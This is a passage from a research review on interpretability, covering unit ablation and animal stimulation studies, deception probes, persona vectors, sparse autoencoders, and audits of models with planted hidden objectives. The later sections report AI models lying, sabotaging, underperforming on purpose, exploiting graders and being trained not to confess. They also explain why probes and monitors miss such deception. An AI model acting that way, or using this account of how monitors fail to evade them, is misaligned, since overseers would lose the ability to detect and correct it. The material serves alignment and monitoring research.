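This result partly follows from the method. A unit that prefers other classes is already nearly inactive on pictures of the target class, so setting it to zero changes little. To find out whether the network uses that inactivity as evidence, researchers would have to switch the unit on. The choice of replacement value also matters in other ways. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that fixing units at their average activity did more damage than fixing them at zero.

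Two readouts that are about equally accurate can also draw on different parts of a network. In *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle used two fitting methods to predict activity in a face-selective region of one person's brain from the same AlexNet layer. The methods gave about equally good predictions. For each method, they then removed the 1 percent of units with the largest weights and recorded which of 1,000 categories the network could no longer recognise well. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.15.

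### Legible units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested whether easily interpreted units matter more than confusing ones. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They scored each unit by how much it preferred one class:

selectivity = (average response to its favourite class − average response to the other classes) ÷ (sum of those two averages)

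A score of 1 means the unit is active for only one class, and a score of 0 means it responds equally to all classes. The researchers then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss on new pictures increased.

A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much damage removing it did. The correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.43 in the CIFAR-10 network. In the CIFAR-10 network, removing more selective units therefore tended to do less damage, but this came almost entirely from the early layers. In later layers there was no relationship, although units there were more selective on average. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, summarise the finding as "cat neurons" being no more important than neurons with no obvious preference. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*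 (2020) reports a stronger result, that deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance while deleting non-selective units reduced it. Even so, networks with both kinds of unit performed best.

The index measures a unit's preference for a class, which is narrower than legibility. A wheel detector is easy to describe but responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so it would get a modest score. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not test selectivity for features like wheels, so their result doesn't show that legible units in general are unimportant.

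They also found that networks that generalised better tended to withstand the removal of units better. They trained some networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them, and then removed more and more units in random order. The accuracy of these networks on their training pictures fell sooner than that of networks trained on true labels. The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design and data, the five that generalised best withstood removal better than the five that generalised worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to removal correlated with test accuracy at 0.91.

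Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so removing units at random is more likely to hit something the network needs. Memorising networks were also more sensitive to random noise added to all units at once, so the finding applies to directions in general, not only to individual units. If this finding extends to larger systems, single units may account for the least behaviour in the networks that generalise best. The experiments covered only image classifiers tested on the same kind of pictures they were trained on.

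### Accuracy on a single class

Removing a single unit can severely reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

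Both results can hold because overall accuracy is an average across 365 classes. A 23-point loss on one class lowers it by about 0.06 points, and even losing all accuracy on that class would lower it by less than 0.3. Removing a unit that serves only one class therefore can't have much effect on overall accuracy, while removing a less selective unit can do a little damage to hundreds of classes. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units, but did more damage to the worst-hit class.

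This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, where losing one of the ten classes could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points. Something else, such as several units having the same function, probably contributed to that result. Zhou and colleagues' figures are also somewhat inflated, because for each unit they removed, they picked the class whose accuracy fell most, and with 365 classes some will do badly by chance.

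Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by choosing units on the training pictures and measuring the loss of accuracy on new ones. They studied the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another scene classifier, and labelled its units with a later version of the overlap method. The four units whose removal most harmed recognition of ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered ski-resort accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, report that removing the snow unit alone lowers it by 9 to 10 points.

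| Units removed, out of 512 | Ski-resort accuracy (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Ski-resort accuracy here is the average of the share of ski resorts recognised and the share of other scenes correctly rejected. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, an accuracy of 81.4 percent means it recognised about 63 percent of ski resorts, and an accuracy of 53.5 percent means it recognised about 7 percent. Removing the snow unit would then have lowered the share of ski resorts recognised by nearly 20 percentage points.

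The same pattern held across classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53 percent on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by less than 4 points. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes matched human concepts better than units important to one class or none. So at least in this layer, more important units tend to be more legible, if legibility means matching a nameable object or part.

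This is good evidence that unit-level methods can find causes in the late layers of an image network. But the researchers needed a list of classes to find the damage. Someone who removed the snow unit and checked only the average would have concluded that it did nothing. The same check could miss a unit involved in a rare behaviour, such as misleading a user in particular circumstances.

Bau and colleagues also changed units in a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree area, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had covered. Switching on 20 door units added a door where there had been a window, but not in the sky or on a tree. The door units' effect depended on the rest of the network's activity, so "draws a door" would be an incomplete description of what they do.

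### Removing groups with a shared preference

Removing a single unit may have little effect because other units serve the same function. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) therefore removed whole groups. They used an AlexNet trained without labels to tell each picture apart from all others, and identified the units that preferred faces, bodies, scenes or written words. To measure recognition, they trained a simple readout to sort pictures into 1,000 categories from the network's activity.

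Switching off the face units in every layer lowered accuracy on the ten worst-hit categories by 53 points. Switching off the scene units left accuracy on those categories roughly unchanged. The patterns of damage from different groups of units were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Switching off random groups of the same size produced no such differences between categories.

The damage didn't always match the groups' labels. Removing face units harmed recognition of dog breeds, seat belts and cradles. Removing word units harmed recognition of padlocks and dust jackets, which often carry writing, but also of insects. A group's activity on a category before the removal predicted the damage better than its label did, correlating with it at −0.57 on average. The groups were also large. In one late layer, more than a third of all units preferred one of the four kinds of picture.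 The experiment therefore shows that groups of units with a common preference have distinct roles, but it provides less evidence about any single unit.

*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) questions how much such units have in common with the brain regions they resemble. The study compared 35 trained networks with brain scans of eight people. The face, body and scene regions responded to 515 pictures in nearly the same way across people, with typical correlations of 0.98 or above after correcting for noise. The best network's selective units fell short of this by 0.25 to 0.32. Different sets of test pictures also picked out very different units in the same network, so whether a unit counts as a "face unit" depends partly on which faces the experimenter uses.

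They then removed all the selective units and used the rest of the layer to predict the brain's responses. The predictions hardly changed, while predictions from the selective units alone were considerably worse. Hu and colleagues, who include Ratan Murty, cite the study as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task. But this test measured how well researchers could predict brain activity from the network, not how well the network recognised pictures. Removing the face units could ruin recognition of some categories and still leave enough information in the rest of the layer to predict brain activity well. The study is therefore compatible with the damage Prince and colleagues found.

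### Training networks to avoid selective units

Ablation can show that a trained network depends on a unit, but not that it had to learn such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing the training itself:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity in units, and a positive α rewards it. In a CIFAR-10 network, penalising selectivity reduced it by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only 2 points. On a harder image dataset, a moderate penalty improved accuracy by more than 2 points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

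Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only moved class preferences from single units to weighted sums of units, as rotating the layer would. They searched for the most selective sums and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity there too. The networks classified pictures well even though the layers Leavitt and Morcos examined had no strongly class-selective units or directions.

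This doesn't conflict with the snow unit, because one network can depend on a unit that a differently trained network does without. But it does mean that overseers can't assume a capable system will have class-selective units to find, and that training choices made for other reasons could remove them. The caution about features applies here too, because a network without class-selective units could still contain wheel and snow detectors.

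### Stimulating cells in animals

Neuroscientists can test cells by adding activity as well as removing it. The classic experiments used the middle temporal area (MT) of the monkey's visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond most strongly to the same direction of motion. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes how Salzman and colleagues first used an electrode to find the direction that a small cluster of cells responded to most strongly. They then passed a weak current through the electrode while the monkey watched a cloud of moving dots and reported their overall direction with an eye movement.

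The current made monkeys choose the cluster's preferred direction more often. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) concluded from this and related work that judgements of motion rely heavily on these cells. The size of the effect varied greatly between experiments, so a cell's influence depends on more than its preferred direction.

Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) did a similar experiment in the lateral intraparietal area, which is closer to the decision. Its cells respond to locations the monkey may look at. When the researchers stimulated a cluster, the monkey chose the cluster's preferred location more often and faster, and chose the opposite location more slowly. In both areas, researchers predicted the direction of a causal effect from the cells' responses. But they stimulated clusters of similar cells, and the choices concerned movement and location, which are much simpler than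 a goal.

Stimulating one cell has a smaller effect. *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* describes an experiment in which researchers trained rats to lick when they felt weak electrical pulses in the part of the cortex that senses touch, then mixed in trials that activated a single cell. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, found that single-cell stimulation induced a response in 5 percent of trials on average, with large differences between cells. Stimulating excitatory cells, which activate others, produced only a weak tendency to respond. Stimulating inhibitory cells, which suppress others, had stronger but more variable effects.

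Borst and Houweling (2018) later reported, in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, that an excitatory cell's influence was related to how it responded when the rat's whiskers moved. Strong activity in a single highly sensitive cell was enough to improve detection. Here a cell's responses helped predict its importance, unlike in the later layers of Morcos and colleagues' networks. However, detecting a touch is about the simplest judgement an animal can make, and it takes place early in sensory processing.

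### Compensation after damage

Removing part of a system can also mislead because the rest of the system reacts. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a song-related brain region in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts singing immediately, but permanently destroying it impairs singing only for a while. This is probably because the sudden loss of input disrupts downstream regions, even though they can produce the song without that input once they have adjusted. The temporary experiment therefore exaggerates the region's role in singing.

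Recovery doesn't always restore the original mechanism. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted a large share of the inhibitory cells in another song area of the songbird brain. The song was degraded for 30 to 90 days and then returned almost to its original form. Some brain activity remained abnormal, including lower firing in single cells when the lights were off. Someone who tested only the recovered song would have concluded that the muted cells were unnecessary.

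Backup systems can hide a component's role from the start. *Methods matter* gives the example of two brain areas, one in the frontal cortex and one in the midbrain, that can each trigger eye movements. Permanent damage to either area causes temporary problems, while damage to both causes lasting ones. Hu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in mice that had to remember a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced a frontal area on one side of the brain, its activity soon returned to the pattern for that movement. When they silenced the area on both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to act.

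An artificial network can't recover between experiments unless someone retrains it, but it can compensate for damage while processing a single input. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which researchers removed attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Components later in the network partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied with the input. If removing a component has only a small effect, then, the component may do little, or others may have compensated for its loss.

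Redundant units cause the same problem. If two units both detect snow and either is enough for the next layer, removing one at a time will make both look useless. Leavitt and Morcos raise this objection to single-unit ablation. They cite Amjad and others, who agreed with Morcos and colleagues when they removed units one at a time but found selectivity beneficial when they removed units cumulatively. Zhou and colleagues found that damage can accumulate quickly. Removing the five most informative units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets had almost no effect.

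Testing every combination of units is impractical because a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and vastly more sets of three or more. Researchers usually choose which units to remove together by looking at the layer's joint activity or at the connections between units.

### Causal accounts built from units

Two recent projects built causal explanations of language models from individual units, using the connections between units and the measured effects of changing them. In one, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron could connect to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the model's performance on that task. They removed a unit by fixing it at its average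 activity. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss.

One task was to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. This explains a small computation completely, using units that people can understand, and the researchers checked the explanation by removing everything outside the circuit.

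Making the weights sparser reduces what a model of a given size can do. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than in deployed models. The tasks were also mostly about code syntax. Still, together with Leavitt and Morcos's result, their work suggests that the legibility of units depends heavily on training and isn't fixed by depth or abstraction.

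In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2025), Arora and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, studied ordinary language models without retraining them. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to a particular answer and kept the most influential ones. On a test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's choice. Circuits built from neurons inside the layers were about as small as those built from SAE features.

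They also studied questions that require an unstated step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Small sets of neurons represented the step from the city to its state, and changing their activity changed the answer. This step is more abstract than an edge or a quotation mark, and it lies between the input and the decision, so the result is some of the best evidence against the claim that unit-level methods fail there.

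However, a neuron with a clear role in one circuit can still respond to unrelated things on other inputs, so these results don't show that the neurons are legible in general. The method also starts from a known answer and works backwards to the neurons that influenced it, so an overseer who suspects a hidden goal but has never seen it affect an answer would have nothing to trace.

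## Controlled tests of reading goals from whole-layer activity

To find out which methods could reveal a hidden goal, researchers need models whose goals they already know, either because they planted the goals or because the models' behaviour makes them obvious.

Finding a goal is harder than finding a topic. Suppose a shopping assistant has a hidden goal of promoting one brand. Some of its activity will rise whenever the brand comes up, but that shows only that the assistant recognises the name. A representation of the goal should predict what the assistant will recommend in new situations, such as other products or languages. Suppressing that representation should also lead the assistant to recommend other brands, without making it less competent.

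### Channels that tracked a target

Unit-level reading came close to this standard in a small network that solves mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied this network, which has 15 convolutional layers and which another group had trained to find a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner, because it had learned an unintended second goal.

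A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. By looking at the maps, the researchers found 11 channels whose activity marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity of these channels with activity from a different maze and checked whether the network's preferred move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the matching spot in the maze.

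The edits gave only partial control. The researchers scored them by the typical probability of each correct move along the direct path to the chosen spot. Averaged over the squares of small mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

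The 11 channels are interpretable and affect behaviour, but they represent where the cheese is, not a preference for going there. After an edit, the agent sometimes ignored the marked spot, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Three distances in the maze, including the distance from the dividing square to the cheese, predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy which goal the agent would pursue, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese. Mini and colleagues located circuits only for the cheese, and not for the corner, which was the unintended goal and so the one an overseer would most want to find.

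### Training a probe for deception

A goal such as misleading a user has no position on a map, and researchers usually look for it with a linear probe. The probe takes the activations of a layer, h₁ to hₙ, and computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

probability of deception = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−score</sup>)

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

loss = −average log(probability given to the correct label) + λ × (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

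The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to rely on quirks of a few examples.

The result depends heavily on those examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues followed a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They gave Gemma 2 9B simple factual statements as its own replies, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They ignored the last five tokens of each reply, so a sentence about the blue whale, for example, stopped before it became true or false. The remaining text was therefore the same under both instructions. They averaged the activity over the remaining tokens at layer 20, about halfway through the model, and trained the probe to tell which instruction the model had been given.

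Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the 2025 probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception that was not in their training data, including concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety tests.

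The recipe worked much less well on Gemma. Across ten datasets the average AUROC was 0.689, and on a dataset of deliberate underperformance it was 0.518. When the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the information was available, but the probes did not generalize from one kind of lie to another.

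Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out what affects probe performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance. The choice of layer explained 2.7 percent, though they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797. They chose it after seeing the results, so this is an upper limit, and an overseer who did not know what kind of lie to expect would probably do worse.

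### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

A probe with a high AUROC may still not be useful as a monitor, because someone has to set a threshold and deal with the false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that read layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash to detect falsification in transcripts of AI agents at work. Its AUROC was 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the transcripts with falsification, but at 1 percent it caught only 18.9 percent. The transcripts also came from a different model, Gemini, so the probe read GLM's reaction to another model's deception rather than the state of the model that deceived.

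Even a 1 percent false-positive rate is high when lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are lies, and a probe catches half of them while flagging 1 percent of honest answers. It would flag 50 lies and 999 honest answers, so about 95 percent of its flags would be false.

None of the detectors in a recent comparison did even this well. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that four open models produced. They set thresholds to flag 1 percent of the honest answers in each dataset. Each of the six detectors they tested this way caught at most 47 percent of the lies on any model.

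The hardest dataset consists of questions about hazardous subjects, where the model falsely denies knowing answers it has been shown to know. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe at the middle layer generally scored lies above honest answers but flagged none of the 139 lies. This can happen because the threshold for flagging a lie was set using answers to ordinary instructions. If the lies scored 3, the honest answers scored 1, and the threshold was set at 5 because 1 percent of ordinary answers scored above that, the probe would separate lies from honest answers perfectly and still miss every lie.

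The ranking itself may reflect only the wording of the replies. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, and checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A probe could score well by detecting "I do not know", whether or not the model knows the answer.

A probe meant to detect what a model represents as true can also end up detecting the answer the model is about to give. The two always agree when the model answers honestly, so training a probe only on honest answers can't separate them. If the probe has learned to detect the answer, it will be wrong whenever the model lies. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, truth probes trained only on honest answers had AUROCs near zero at the final layer of a model rewarded for answering falsely. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts reached 1.000 at the same layer, which shows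 that the low scores came from the training data and that the model still represented the truth.

Deception may also be detectable along many directions in a model's activity. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise arguments for plausible but wrong answers. They repeatedly found a direction that worked, removed it from the activity, and searched for another. They found about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones. This fits a distributed code, although some directions could reflect side effects of deception, such as a change of style. Removing only one direction might change little, as with redundant units.

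### Persona vectors

A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another:

persona vector = average activity on responses that show a trait − average activity on responses that do not

In the three-unit layer from the cat and dog example, subtracting the average activity for dog pictures from the average for cat pictures gives the weights 1, 1 and −1, the direction that separated the pictures perfectly. Researchers can monitor a trait by projecting new activity onto its vector, or steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activity as it generates text.

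In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits from two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, using a method they credit to Chen and colleagues (2025). Steering with these vectors had its largest effects on traits that the models did not normally show, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. It barely changed the nine traits related to working as an agent, including being goal-oriented and ethical, which were already strong in both models and had little room to increase. The main experiment only added vectors, so it cannot show whether subtracting one would weaken the behaviour, which is the more important question for a goal.

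Zeng and colleagues could not extract a vector for "evil" from gpt-oss-20b with the standard procedure, because the model refused to write the examples the procedure averages over. They extracted the vector from a fine-tuned copy of the model (one with some additional training) instead, and it also worked in the original. A model can therefore have a usable vector for a trait even when the standard procedure fails to find it.

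The difference in average activity between two groups reflects everything that differs between them, not just the intended trait. Al Zami and colleagues subtracted the average activity of honest role-play from that of deceptive role-play, and included roles that falsely deny knowledge. On three of the four models, the resulting direction transferred between kinds of lie better than probes trained on a single dataset. They then looked only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", which included both lies and honest answers. On two models, none of their three main persona directions separated the two better than random directions typically do, because the directions had mainly reflected how a reply was worded.

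To remove that cue, they built a direction from 60 questions a model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and put the same denial after every question. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The two sets of questions still differed in subject and form, so the direction may not measure knowledge alone. The experiment illustrates how much a population-level method can depend on a well-chosen comparison.

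### Features linked to broad misbehaviour

The best evidence that researchers can find something like a character trait inside a model comes from work on a side effect of training called emergent misalignment. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. After training on incorrect car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

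The OpenAI researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features at GPT-4o's middle layer. They measured how much each feature's average activity rose after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 candidates. They then steered the model with each candidate and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. They called the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Several of the others responded to sarcasm.

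Adding the toxic persona feature's direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The rise in the feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all training subjects. The feature therefore met both conditions for a goal representation, at least for a broad disposition. Although its label was short, the SAE had found it from the whole layer's activity.

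When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the feature's activity had already risen at 5 percent bad examples, while the models still showed no misbehaviour on the test. They started to misbehave on it when between 25 and 75 percent of the examples were bad, depending on the subject. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which showed no misbehaviour on the same test but was more deceptive in other ways.

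However, the models differed in what they did wrong, and no single feature reproduced any model's full pattern of misbehaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct, which a shift towards one bad character would not explain. To cancel out features related only to the subject of the training examples, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares each misaligned model with one trained on harmless examples from the same subject.

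Wang and colleagues call this a relatively easy case, because they already knew about the behaviour, could reproduce it at will, and had the model from before the fine-tuning. They report progressing faster with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions. SAEs gave them this advantage in generating ideas, but have done less well when researchers know the target in advance.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes on the same task

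In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both methods on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained on activity from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 examples. The main test used 3,850 examples from different datasets, including harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless requests that quoted harmful text, for example to ask for synonyms.

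An ordinary linear probe generalised better than SAE features, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of examples and 0.999 on new ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

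The SAE caused part of the problem by discarding relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity, its AUROC on the new examples fell by up to 0.048. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few features, or it may be a combination that the SAE failed to learn.

SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. One of the most predictive features responded to question marks, and it was predictive because only the harmless training examples contained questions. The researchers corrected this and other flaws before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE. Because of these and similar results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

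*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a broader comparison, covering scarce examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changed conditions. On average, probes based on SAE features did worse than ordinary probes in all four. The researchers could also find dataset flaws without using SAEs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) is somewhat more favourable to SAEs. On the question of whether a model can answer from the text provided, the best SAE features were about 80 percent accurate and linear probes about 90 percent. Outside the training domain, a few individual features matched the probe.

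An overseer who browses features instead of training a probe has to rely on the features' labels. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features labelled as deception respond when a model lies. They had 38 models play a game that a player could win by lying about its team, and every model lied at least once. In the Gemma model they examined, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down did not stop the lying, although the same procedure stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

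These features may respond to text about deception rather than to deception itself. Someone who looked only at passages that activate them would probably not notice the difference. In a second experiment, the same researchers ignored the labels and plotted the joint activity of all the features on 149 prompts about insider trading. The cases in which the model made the illegal trade formed a separate cluster from those in which it refused. This is weak evidence that deception can be read from the features' joint activity, because some of the most informative features concerned financial trades and trading code, so the clusters may only separate trading from not trading. The experiments were also small, with 2 to 30 games per model.

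### Audits of models with planted objectives

Someone who does not know what to look for cannot choose a feature or train a probe in advance. To simulate this situation, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to get high scores from the automated graders used in training by exploiting their biases, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

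Human teams can play such a game only once, so Anthropic repeated it with AI agents that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and combining the findings of many raised the rate to 42 percent. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to success. In one example, an agent suspected from the model's internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent asked for travel advice about Switzerland and confirmed its suspicion when the model suggested packing bottled water.

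That test covered only one model with one objective. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user. They trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation. The table compares some of the tools.

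| Addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue raw text, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with varied prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply, with varied prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records of automated behavioural tests | 30.9% |
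| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In this benchmark, population-level methods were often unnecessary for finding a hidden behaviour and sometimes made it harder. The three best tools do not use the model's internal activity. Tools that do, including SAEs and steering, raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession. They made little difference for models trained on conversations. With stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than conversation alone.

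The agents failed partly because of how they used the tools. One group of models cheated on programming problems by writing code that only worked for the known test cases. The SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. The SAE was more helpful with models that were biased against the regulation of AI. Agents found this bias in 8 of 16 attempts with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it. However, supplying the start of the model's reply, with prompts from a second model, worked in 15 of 16 attempts.

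Behavioural tests may have done well because the planted behaviours were observable. A biased model, for example, will probably show its bias during a conversation about AI policy. Such tests have much less to find when a goal affects behaviour only in rare circumstances. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game in which investigators without access to the models' internals failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

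Some dangerous models are easy to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent to examine five models. The pair correctly identified the three trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. However, the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

### The Jacobian lens

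Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, a newer method that estimates which words a layer's current activity makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. The lens doesn't require labelled examples or a separately trained list of features.

Suppose we change a layer's activity very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer's activity, at the same position in the text and at later ones. For small changes the effect is nearly proportional, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. The lens averages these matrices over many positions in 1,000 texts:

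J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in this layer's activity)

To read some new activity h, it multiplies h by J and applies the model's own final step:

word scores = softmax(W × normalise(J × h))

W contains the model's output weights for each word in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. J is averaged over many texts to capture what the activity generally makes the model more likely to say, since a matrix from a single text would mostly describe how the model uses a concept in that text. An older method, the logit lens, applies the output step directly to the middle layers, as if J changed nothing. The two methods give similar readings near the end of the model, but the Jacobian lens also works in earlier layers.

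In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. While the model wrote a word from that sentence, the lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction, the model answered "rugby".

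They also tested whether these directions affect the model's answers more than the rest of the activity does. They split each concept's activity into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation, but exchanging it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they exchanged the remainder. A method that looked for the largest patterns in the activity could easily have missed the part that controlled the model's answers.

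The lens gives mostly meaningless readings in the first third of the model. After that its readings name abstract concepts, until the last few layers, where they switch to the next word. This matches other evidence that abstract content peaks before the end of the model. It also goes against the idea that such content is unreadable where it is most abstract, because in the layers where the readings name abstract concepts, directions through the whole layer have meanings that a person can look up in the model's vocabulary.

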